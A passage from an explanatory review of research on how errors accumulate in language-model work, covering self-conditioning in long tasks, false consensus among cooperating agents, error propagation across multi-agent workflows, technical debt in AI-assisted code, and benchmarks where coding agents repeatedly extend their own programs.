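Testing whether errors cause more errors requires changing the number of past errors while keeping everything else the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

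All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore came from the models getting worse at the addition or the lookup itself, not from carrying a wrong total forward.

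To test whether the length of the conversation alone caused this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this further drop *self-conditioning* and suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

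This is amplification within a single conversation, which the experiment isolates much better than the document test can. Inserting errors shows how strongly a model reacts to mistakes in its history, but not how often it makes mistakes on its own. Larger models completed more turns but were no less sensitive to past errors.

On this task, at least, earlier errors made later ones more likely only in models that answered without reasoning first. Models that reasoned first could also do many more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

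Reasoning does not always prevent errors from accumulating, though. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and both lost about half of the content in DELEGATE-52. Each interaction started in a new session, so the models saw the document their previous answers had produced, including any errors, but not the answers themselves. Heavy losses can therefore occur without the kind of self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured.

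### How a false statement comes to look like agreement

When several agents work together, each one reads what the others have written. Suppose that the billing company from the earlier example asks four agents to explain last month's revenue and gives them a shared page of notes. The first agent reads the faulty manual and writes that the contracts require half-to-even rounding. The second calculates the expected revenue and labels its result "under the contractual rounding rule". The third summarises the notes and repeats the rule. If the fourth agent then questions the rule, it will find three entries that agree, even though only the first agent consulted a source, and that source was the wrong one.

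*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the habits that let errors pass from one agent to the next. Agents use each other's statements as premises, treat repetition as support, and store unverified claims where other agents will later retrieve them. These habits are normally useful, because a team in which every agent verified everything from scratch would gain little from dividing the work.

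A statement can also appear in many messages without doing harm, for instance if agents quote it to question it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) therefore counts an agent as having *adopted* a falsehood only if the agent commits to it or reasons from it. A group reaches *false consensus* when adoption rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds, which excludes errors that agents take up briefly and then drop. In the billing example, the second agent counts as having adopted the rule because its revenue figure depends on it.

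Agents may also change a correct answer to match the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this *conformity bias* and notes that it reinforces itself, because each agent that joins the apparent majority makes the majority look stronger to the next. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a similar process in which agents endorse a false claim one after another, until the whole group shares what began as a local error. Agents that run on the same model can also make the same mistake without exchanging messages, like the three reviewers that misread a contract in the same way.

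To measure such a cascade, researchers have to judge every intermediate message as well as the final answer. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) treats a team as a chain of agents and scores each agent's output for unsupported content. The score combines a comparison with reference material and a language model's rating, giving the comparison more weight when the references are reliable. When references are sparse, the score depends mainly on the language model, which may also fail to flag the false claim.

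### Workflows that damp errors and workflows that spread them

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in groups of AI agents and followed them through six ways of organising the agents. The agents worked in sequence, voted in parallel, debated, reported to a supervisor, revised their work over a fixed number of rounds (*feedback*) or exchanged messages directly with one another (*mesh*). The researchers used three Qwen models and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and ran each question once normally and once with a planted error. Because the errors were planted, the results show how errors spread, not how often agents make them.

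Accuracy depended most on where the error entered. When a false fact went into the input shared by all the agents, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When it reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, apparently because the other agents still had the correct information and often prevailed. A mistake in a shared specification or notes file is therefore much more dangerous than the same mistake in one agent's instructions.

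The loss of accuracy also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the error in the shared input, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback workflow. The mesh may have done worse because its agents see the false fact in their own input and again in their neighbours' messages. More accurate teams were not necessarily more robust. When no errors were planted, the 122-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy in every workflow, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when errors were planted in the shared input.

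Yu and colleagues also built a mathematical model, REPA, to predict how far an error will spread. For each agent, they estimate how much a change in its input changes its output. In a simple chain, these factors multiply. If three agents each pass on 80% of a discrepancy, 0.8^3, or about 51%, reaches the end. If each one enlarges it by 20%, the final discrepancy is 73% larger than the original. When an error can take several routes to the final answer, REPA adds up the contributions from each route. The full model uses a matrix for each agent instead of a single number, because one type of error can turn into another, as when an agent receives a wrong date and invents an event to explain it.

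On new questions, REPA's ranking of the test conditions by how strongly they spread errors had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. A regression from the planted error directly to the final output reached 0.47. REPA was much less accurate at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 or 0.26. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers' check of its reliability does not cover the scores used in this test.

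The method can help trace errors to their source. An agent's output may be poor only because its input was poor. When the researchers disabled one agent and looked for the one whose output had changed most, they identified the disabled agent 43% of the time. When they first subtracted the deterioration that each agent had inherited from those before it, they identified it 77% of the time.

### What a 17-fold amplification means

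*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. Teams and single agents had the same total token budget. In *independent* teams, agents worked separately and a final step combined their results without comparing them. *Centralized* teams had a coordinator that reviewed the work, *decentralized* teams debated, and *hybrid* teams did both. The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4.

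Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as a *trace-level* measure, which uses the text the agents produced as they worked to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. Single agents already failed 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of tasks failed by teams to tasks failed by single agents at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the paper give similar or smaller ratios.

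| Structure | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

If n agents each handle one part of a task, each fails independently with probability p, and one failure spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1−p)^n. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) notes that this is never more than n times p. A team of four therefore fails at most four times as often as one of its members.

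The evidence that amplified errors explain the teams' results is also weak. When Kim and colleagues used regression to predict success, the trace-level measure had no significant effect once they accounted for other features such as efficiency and overhead. They conclude that those features explain the differences between structures better than error propagation does. The measure has only one value for each structure, so the analysis could hardly separate its effect from that of everything else that distinguishes a debate from a coordinated team.

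The study's data on factual errors are more informative about how errors spread. Teams whose work was checked by a coordinator or by other agents made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions. Agents in centralized teams left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams, which exchanged the most messages, accumulated more numerical errors than single agents because rounding mistakes passed from agent to agent.

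Even so, centralized teams completed no more tasks overall than single agents. Coordination took up tokens that the agents could have used for the task, and whether teams did better depended on the type of work. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, centralized teams scored 81% higher than single agents. On Minecraft planning, where every step depends on the one before, all types of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents.

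Adding agents therefore does not by itself provide the protection that von Neumann got from extra components. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that his copies all did the same calculation, while agents who divide up a task do different parts of it. No other agent's work can outvote a wrong part, so the result is correct only if every part is. The paper also cites earlier experiments with deliberately faulty agents, in which teams with a supervisor held up better than groups of equals. Research on communication that it cites found that a moderate number of links worked best, because useful corrections do not spread when there are too few links and false statements reach everyone when there are too many.

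## Technical debt in software that AI helps to write

People keep changing software for years, so code that works today can cause errors later by making changes harder to get right. Programmers call such shortcomings *technical debt*.

### Principal and interest

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in a 1992 report on WyCASH+, a program for managing cash investments. His team released early versions quickly and rewrote parts of the program many times as they learned more about the problem. In the report, whose text appears in benforeva's *Visualizing the revisions to Ward Cunningham's famous essay on the debt metaphor* (2023), Cunningham wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Until then, every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest,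 and enough unpaid debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill.

Later writers added the term *principal*. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, define it as the work needed to modernise and restructure the code. Interest is then the extra cost of every change until someone does that work. Suppose that the billing company from the earlier example has written its price of 25 cents an hour into three functions:

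```python
def invoice(hours):
    return hours * 25

def refund(hours):
    return hours * 25

def quote(hours):
    return hours * 25
```

Leaving rounding aside, all three functions give the right answer. If moving the price into one shared place takes two hours, the principal is two hours. If each price change takes an extra half hour because someone has to find and edit all three copies, the interest is half an hour per change. The interest adds up to the principal after four changes, which takes four months if the price changes monthly and four years if it changes yearly. In the yearly case, the company might sensibly leave the code alone. Fowler (2009) likewise notes in *Technical Debt Quadrant* that debt in a rarely touched part of a program may not be worth repaying.

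Interest can also take the form of errors. A developer who updates the price in two functions and misses the third leaves a latent flaw that will give customers refunds at the old price. Technical debt can therefore raise the flaw rate of later contributions even if the code contains no error yet. It can also slow repairs. A senior developer told Anderson and colleagues that nobody fixes the debt, which causes more emergencies, which leave no time to fix it.

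### Bugs, vulnerabilities and ageing code

The repeated price differs from a *bug*, which makes a program do the wrong thing, because it causes no harm until someone has to change the price. In Python, `round(12.5)` returns 12, which is a bug in a billing system whose contracts promise 13. The company loses money from that bug even if nobody edits the code again.

A *vulnerability* lets an attacker misuse a program. Liu and colleagues give an example from data-formulator, a Microsoft project in which Copilot wrote the database query `db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {source_name}")`. The program puts the table name the user supplies straight into the query. An ordinary name works as intended, but an attacker may be able to enter text that the database treats as part of the command. The query stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it.

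Code also *ages* when the systems around it change, even if whoever wrote it made no mistake and took no shortcut. The line `from collections import Mapping` worked in older versions of Python but fails in version 3.10 and later, because Python's developers moved `Mapping` to a different module.

Researchers often use "technical debt" more broadly than this. Liu and colleagues count correctness errors, security problems and *code smells* as debt. Code smells are patterns that make code harder to understand or maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. In one of their examples, Claude Code wrote a routine for ArchiveBox, a program that saves web pages. The routine loads a data file and ends with `except: pass`, which makes the program ignore any error. If the file is damaged, the program continues without the data and displays no message. This smell may never cause harm by itself, but it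 can hide another flaw that does.

### Debt that nobody chose

Fowler distinguishes deliberate debt from inadvertent debt, and prudent debt from reckless debt, because a team can plan only for debt it knows about. A team that knowingly copies a price into three functions to meet a deadline can record the decision, estimate the extra work it will cause and schedule the fix. If the team doesn't know about the copies, it may discover them only when a price change goes wrong. Fowler considers some inadvertent debt unavoidable, because even excellent developers may need a year on a project to learn what the design should have been.

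Cunningham's own idea of debt was close to this. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a later video, he rejects the view that debt means writing code poorly and cleaning it up afterwards. He wants programmers to write code that reflects their current understanding as well as they can, even if it is partial. When they learn more, they can see what they were thinking and revise the code.

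Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* that developers can take on AI-written code without fully understanding its logic and assumptions, which makes technical debt harder to fix. If a developer accepts the code without working through it, there may be nobody on the team who understands it. The paper reviews 104 sources, but 73 are blogs, forum posts, industry reports and similar material, so it is better evidence of what worries programmers than of how much debt AI creates.

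AI systems might also make technical debt easier to remove. One developer interviewed by Anderson and colleagues expected that a suitably trained AI system could reduce it quickly. To find out whether AI systems add more debt than they remove, researchers have to measure both.

### Following 302,579 commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom*, the study by Liu and colleagues that describes the undefined constant in librealsense, attempts such a count. The researchers searched public activity on GitHub from January 2024 to March 2026 for commits with an explicit sign of AI authorship, such as an agent's account name or a line listing Claude as a co-author. They kept projects that at least 100 users had starred (bookmarked) and that contained some production code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The latest version of the paper covers 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories, made with GitHub Copilot,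 Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin.

For each commit, the researchers ran static analysers on the affected files before and after the change. Pylint and ESLint checked for code smells and correctness errors, and Semgrep checked for security problems. Adding a line at the top of a file moves every old warning down by one line, so the researchers matched warnings by rule, message and approximate position. They counted an unmatched warning in the later version as introduced by the commit if it was on a line the commit had changed, and an unmatched warning in the earlier version as fixed.

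They then searched the latest version of each project for every issue that an AI commit had introduced. Because code moves as a file changes, they looked for the same rule violation in similar surrounding code, and they tracked renamed files.

The commits introduced 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells. Only 27,677 commits, or 9.1%, introduced any issue that the tools could detect, and these introduced 17.5 each on average. Some were probably large commits that added whole files at once.

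Of the issues the researchers tracked, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project. The number of surviving issues grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026.

Developers fixed some issues quickly. In ArchiveBox, they took only hours to remove the instruction to ignore errors. In firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, a maintainer took 42 days to fix a call that used an undefined variable. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to another project, so the program could wait indefinitely if the server didn't respond. The request was still in the project's latest version when the researchers checked.

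The survival rates also suggest that developers remove many issues soon after they appear and leave most of the rest for a long time. In an earlier version of the paper, which put overall survival at 24.2%, developers had removed about three-quarters of the issues introduced in the previous three months. If every issue had the same chance of removal each month, almost none would last nine months at that pace, yet 19.2% of issues older than nine months survived. The comparison is imperfect because the older issues came from earlier AI tools and partly from different projects.

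The slow-to-repair flaws in the earlier calculation were hidden, but a team may know about some of the issues that survive in this study. For example, it may decide that an unused variable isn't worth an edit.

### What the 9.1% measures

The researchers kept any project with some Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, but did not analyse tests, documentation, configuration files or other languages. The 302,579 commits therefore probably include many in which the analysers had nothing to examine. Among commits that changed code the tools could read, the share with a new warning would be higher than 9.1%, which is therefore not the chance that an AI system writes flawed code.

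This may explain why figures in the earlier version of the paper seem inconsistent. Liu and colleagues reported there that 8.7% of all commits introduced an issue, but that rates for individual tools ranged from 17.3% for Copilot to 28.7% for Gemini. An overall rate cannot be lower than every rate that goes into it, so the two sets of figures must have used different denominators. They would be compatible if the tool rates covered only commits with code to analyse.

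The latest version gives rates of 7.5% to 14.8% for the five tools, which is consistent with the overall rate of 9.1%, but it does not explain the revision. The new tool rates average about 9.9%, so a small discrepancy remains. The rates cannot be used to rank the tools by quality, because developers may use one assistant for small repairs and another for new features.

The 9.1% is also a poor measure of errors that a static analyser cannot recognise. The faulty billing function is valid Python, so the analyser would not warn about it. In the earlier version of the paper, 82% of the runtime bugs were undefined variables or references, which such tools are good at finding. The study therefore mostly counts problems that a team could have found with free software before accepting the commit.

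### What the same commits removed

AI commits also fixed problems that were already in the code, and they removed slightly more code smells than they added (449,984 removed and 431,850 added, according to the earlier version of the paper). The count of 100,000 surviving issues includes problems that AI commits added but leaves out the older ones they removed, so it does not show that the projects had 100,000 more problems than they would have had without AI.

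A difference of about 4% is too small to show that AI made the code cleaner, though, especially as the method treats additions and removals differently. A new warning counts only if it falls on a line that the commit changed, but a warning that disappears counts as fixed wherever it was. If an AI system deletes a function that contains five smells, the study counts five fixes. If it renames a constant but leaves the old name on a line it didn't change, the study does not attribute the resulting error to the commit. When that line is in a different file, the before-and-after comparison doesn't cover it.

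The results for security are worse. In the earlier version of the paper, AI commits added nearly twice as many security issues as they fixed, and more correctness errors than they removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that code smells follow simple, repetitive patterns that AI systems handle well, while bugs and security problems require an understanding of how the program behaves. The examples fit this explanation, since an unused variable can be detected from a single file, but judging whether a database query is dangerous requires tracing where the table name comes from. Some of the security warnings concern unsafe habits that no attacker could exploit in practice, so the ratio doesn't directly measure how many exploitable vulnerabilities were added.

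AI commits added security issues and correctness errors to these projects faster than they removed them. But people were also changing the code, and the study does not measure the total number of flaws in each project. The number of surviving issues rose partly because the number of AI commits grew so fast, and it would have risen even if the share of issues that survived had stayed constant.

### Labelled commits and no human baseline

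Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with commits written entirely by people. Developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a group of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code. Without that comparison, the study cannot show whether AI creates more debt than people would have created in the same projects.

The paper cites research from well before the current AI tools, which found that human programmers introduce code smells during normal development and that the smells often remain for a long time. Other work it cites found that technical debt builds up mainly when programmers add new code. If that is still true, AI could increase technical debt simply by helping people write more code.

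The labels also add uncertainty. A developer who copies code from a chat window leaves no sign of it in the project's history, and a commit labelled as AI-written may include substantial human edits. The commits in the study may therefore differ from unlabelled AI work in size or in how carefully people reviewed them. It isn't clear whether this makes the results look better or worse.

The researchers put the precision of their issue detection at 85.9%, so about one reported issue in seven was not a genuine problem. At that rate, roughly 416,000 of the reported issues would be genuine. The survival figure, in contrast, understates the problem, because an issue counts as resolved if someone deletes or entirely rewrites the file, even if nobody had noticed the issue. For example, if a project discards an experimental feature, every issue in that feature will appear to have been fixed.

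### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding assistant, with similar projects that did not. It used a *difference-in-differences* design, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. If adopters went from 100 to 150 commits a month while similar projects went from 100 to 120, the design would attribute 30 of the 50 additional commits to Cursor and treat the other 20 as growth that would have happened anyway.

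Projects adopted Cursor at different times, so later adopters could also serve as a comparison for earlier ones. The method depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. If teams tended to adopt it just before a period of intense work, the estimated effect of Cursor would include some of that work.

According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the findings, adoption in 807 repositories brought a temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. This fits Cunningham's comparison if the teams had borrowed and not repaid. Complex code takes longer to understand, so each later change takes more work. But a temporary gain can have other causes, such as a burst of activity when a team tries a new tool, and complexity is not itself an error, since some programs are complex because they do more.

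The comparison projects probably also contained some code written by earlier AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to existing practice rather than the effect of using AI at all. Liu and colleagues object that studies of this type identify projects that use a tool, often from a configuration file, but not the code that the tool wrote. This makes it hard to trace a particular flaw to its author. It can be an advantage when measuring the effect on a whole project, though, because the estimate includes any extra time people spend working around AI-written code.

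The rise in complexity is compatible with the small net removal of code smells that Liu and colleagues found. An assistant can reduce a project's warnings by deleting unused variables and also complicate its structure by adding a second way of calculating refunds.

### Different effects in small and large projects

In *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, Niemeyer and Wessel (2026) followed 1,091 open-source Python projects. They used an *interrupted time series*, a method that estimates the trend before an event and tests whether its level or slope changed afterwards. The event here was the widespread adoption of generative AI.

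Code debt began to grow faster in small and medium-sized projects but remained stable in large ones. In the large projects, architectural debt, which concerns how the main parts of a program fit together, fell faster than before. But design debt, which usually refers to problems in the structure of individual components, increased significantly. A single figure for the effect of AI on technical debt would hide these opposite trends.

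The results do not fit easily with the warning by Anderson and colleagues that AI-written code is riskiest in older systems, where it can create tangled dependencies. Large projects, which are often old, did better on architecture. They may have had stricter reviews and more automated checks, although size is only a rough proxy for age. Anderson and colleagues were also writing about companies' systems and relied on interviews, the trade press and an economic model, while these results are measurements from open-source projects.

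An interrupted time series also makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from anything else that could have changed the trend at about the same time, such as new versions of Python or a shift in the kinds of project people were starting. The difference-in-differences design handles such changes better, because they affect the comparison group as well.

### Duplicated code and the companies that count it

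The most widely quoted figures on AI and code quality come from GitClear, which sells tools for analysing software development and so benefits when managers worry about the quality of their code. According to Ehsani and colleagues, GitClear examined 211 million lines of code written between 2020 and 2024 and found that copied code had overtaken reused code for the first time. Anderson and colleagues report that GitClear also found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks and a doubling of *churn*, the share of code that developers revise or discard soon after writing it.

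A newer count by GitClear and GitKraken, which also sells software to developers, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of the total and that code reuse was well below its level before AI. GitClear's chief executive, who wrote the report, says this is because an AI system tends to create a new package each time a developer asks for something, where a programmer might have looked for an existing one.

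A real increase in duplication would matter because duplication is the kind of debt in the billing example, where one price appears in three functions. But these counts compare different years, and a rise during the years when AI spread does not show that AI caused it. Google's software delivery research team has the opposite commercial interest, since Google sells AI coding tools. Anderson and colleagues report the team's 2024 finding that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with better documentation and code review but 7.2% lower delivery stability.

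None of these counts measures interest directly. To measure it, researchers would have to give developers or agents the same new task on cleaner and messier versions of one program, then compare the time they took and the errors they made. SlopCodeBench, a test in which AI agents repeatedly extend their own code, comes closer to this than a count of warnings or copied lines.

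## What happens when AI agents keep extending their own code

Most tests of coding agents set a single task and then discard the agent's code. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent receives a copy of a real software project's code and a reported problem to fix. After tests check the fix, the next problem starts from a fresh copy of code that people wrote. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 97%.

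A score from a one-off test cannot show whether flaws accumulate, because the agent never has to extend its earlier code. A refund function with its own copy of the hourly price, as in the billing example, would pass such a test but give wrong refunds once the price changed.

Giving an agent several tasks in a row doesn't necessarily show how its own technical debt accumulates. One set of tasks in *EvoArena* (2026) follows a codebase through a series of changes, but the benchmark applies a reference solution after each one. The agent therefore has to adapt to a changing program, but it never has to deal with technical debt from its own earlier work.

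### Programs that grow in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called *checkpoints*, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and its program from the previous checkpoint, but no record of its earlier reasoning, so it has to work out its own design from the code.

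The requirements describe only what the program should accept and produce, and the agent chooses the internal structure. It never sees the tests, so it has to infer unusual cases from the requirements and a few examples. This is harder than working in a project where agents can run a strong test suite as they go.

In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At checkpoint 1, the tool only has to find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. Checkpoint 2 adds JavaScript and C++, so an agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the program has to change it in many places.

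Checkpoint 3 requires searches that follow the structure of the code. For example, the pattern `print($X)` should match a call to `print` and record whatever is inside the brackets. The text matching from checkpoint 1 is poorly suited to this, so the agent may have to rebuild the search around a parser, a component that works out how the parts of a program fit together. Checkpoint 4 adds more precise ways to select code, along with automatic fixes. Checkpoint 5 adds Go, Rust and Java, which the agent can do in one place if it has kept the language-specific parts separate, but otherwise it has to revisit most of what it has written.

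In one solution, the function `find_matches_in_file` had grown to 117 lines by checkpoint 5. It had a branch for each kind of rule, and more branches inside a loop over the matches.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of how the code changes. *Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It is based on *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a CC of 1, and each decision, such as an `if`, adds 1. The formulas are:

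mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose that an early version of the search tool has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Print the results | 6 | 25 | 30 |
| Find the matches | 12 | 36 | 72 |

Only the matching function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 72/118, or 0.61. If the agent adds structural search by extending that function to 64 lines and a CC of 18, the function's mass doubles to 144 and erosion rises to 0.76. If the agent instead writes a separate function of 25 lines with a CC of 6, erosion falls to 0.49.

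Because of the cutoff, a small change to the code can change the erosion score a lot. A function with a CC of 10 adds nothing to the numerator, while one with a CC of 11 adds its whole mass. Splitting the matching function in two could bring erosion down to zero, even if the result is no easier to understand. Orlanski and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 8 and 12 and reached the same conclusions about what erosion predicts.

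*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are redundant:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful, cloned or both ÷ all lines of code

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are wasteful, cloned or both. Wasteful lines match one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Cloned lines duplicate the structure of other code in the program. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 30 cloned ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35.

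### How the programs changed

None of the 15 models in the paper solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196). This *strict* rate includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one unrepaired mistake at checkpoint 2 can make every later checkpoint fail. When only the tests for the current checkpoint counted, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. When only the main functions counted, it passed 66.8%, slightly less than Claude Opus 4.6 at 67.3%.

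Accumulation explains only some of these failures. At the first checkpoint, where the agents had no earlier code to deal with, they got the main functions right 64.6% of the time but passed every test only about a quarter of the time. By the last checkpoint, these rates had fallen to 35.5% and roughly 7%, even excluding the tests from earlier checkpoints.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled from start to end.

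Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge shows how this happens. Over eight checkpoints, its `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its cyclomatic complexity (CC) from 13 to 92, so its mass grew about 18-fold. At first, the program used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the last checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library with a loop containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for forms such as `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. Changing how the program reads options may now require editing 14 branches. Such duplication accounts for most of the rise in verbosity. The share of cloned lines grew by 96% during the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

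The standard prompt may have encouraged such shortcuts. It told the agent to satisfy the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts with three models. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as very large functions and unnecessary checks, and the other required a plan before any coding. The first had the larger effect on the code:

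| Model | Strict rate, standard → quality prompt | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% → 11.2% | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 |

The agents started with cleaner code, but it generally deteriorated about as fast as before. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last when it was given the list of bad habits. The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

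### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements on 473 maintained Python repositories, using up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |
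| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |

Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the median human repository, and verbosity about seven times as fast. But verbosity also rose in 68% of human repositories (256 of 378), so the agents differ more in how quickly their code becomes verbose than in whether it does. Erosion rose in 53% of human repositories (103 of 196). The paper does not explain why the two totals differ.

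The steps are also hard to compare. An agent's step adds a whole new feature to a small program, while a human step is the gap between two sampled commits, which may contain months of work on a large one. Adding 100 cloned lines to a 1,000-line program that had none raises its verbosity by 9 percentage points, but adding them to a 100,000-line program raises it by only 0.1. This difference in program size could make agents look worse than they are. But if the human steps contain more work, the slow human growth is more impressive than it seems. The factors of five and seven are therefore rough, and it is unclear from the study whether they are too high or too low.

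The difference in average levels does not depend on the size of a step, but it may favour human code. The researchers based the patterns for wasteful code partly on code they had seen agents write, so the patterns may miss wasteful habits that are more common among people. Maintained repositories are also a favourable sample of human work, since people may have abandoned many of the worst-structured projects. A fairer comparison would have programmers solve the same 36 problems under the same conditions.

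### Whether erosion causes later failures

The amount of erosion in a program barely predicted its pass rate at the next checkpoint, with a correlation of −0.018. The number of lines of code was a better predictor, at −0.212. Erosion was slightly more predictive of the next checkpoint's cost, with a correlation of 0.167, but line count was still a much stronger predictor, at 0.502. A long program takes more work to read and change even if its structure is good.

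The prompts provide a second test of whether erosion causes failure, because they changed erosion directly. GPT 5.5's erosion fell by more than half, but the model solved fewer checkpoints. This is evidence against erosion as a main cause of failure in these runs, but the prompt may have done harm in other ways. For example, it told agents to avoid extra defensive checks, and a hidden test may have required some of them. Programs with at most eight checkpoints may also be too small for poor structure to matter much, because an agent can still read most of the code.

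Pass rates may fall at later checkpoints because the tasks are harder, rather than because flaws have accumulated in the code. In the search tool, for example, matching code structure is harder than matching text, even when the existing program is clean. To separate these causes, researchers need to give an agent the same task twice, once with its own earlier code and once with sound code.

### The same tasks, separately and in a chain

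*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark previously called EvoClaw, divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. It compares agents that start each milestone from the human developers' code at that point (the independent setting) with agents that start from whatever they have built so far (the continuous setting). Scores were above 80% in the independent setting, but the best score in the continuous setting was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

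The 38.03% is a score that combines two measures, not a pass rate, although Orlanski and colleagues describe the result as a fall in pass rates. *Recall* is the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass. *Precision* is the share of changed test results that are improvements rather than breakages, with 1 added to the top and bottom of the fraction. The score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. For example, an agent that makes 15 of 17 new tests pass but breaks 30 old ones has a recall of 88%, a precision of 16/46, or 35%, and a score of 50%. A typical milestone has more than 6,000 old tests, so breaking 0.5% of them can lower the score this much. Gemini 3 Pro had the best continuous result by the stricter standard of passing all the tests, at 13.37%.

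Since the tasks were the same in both settings, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% on the chain. The continuous runs were much longer, so session length may explain some of the loss, but errors from earlier milestones clearly caused much of it. Deng and colleagues followed individual tests through the chain and found that inherited failures made up a growing share of all failures.

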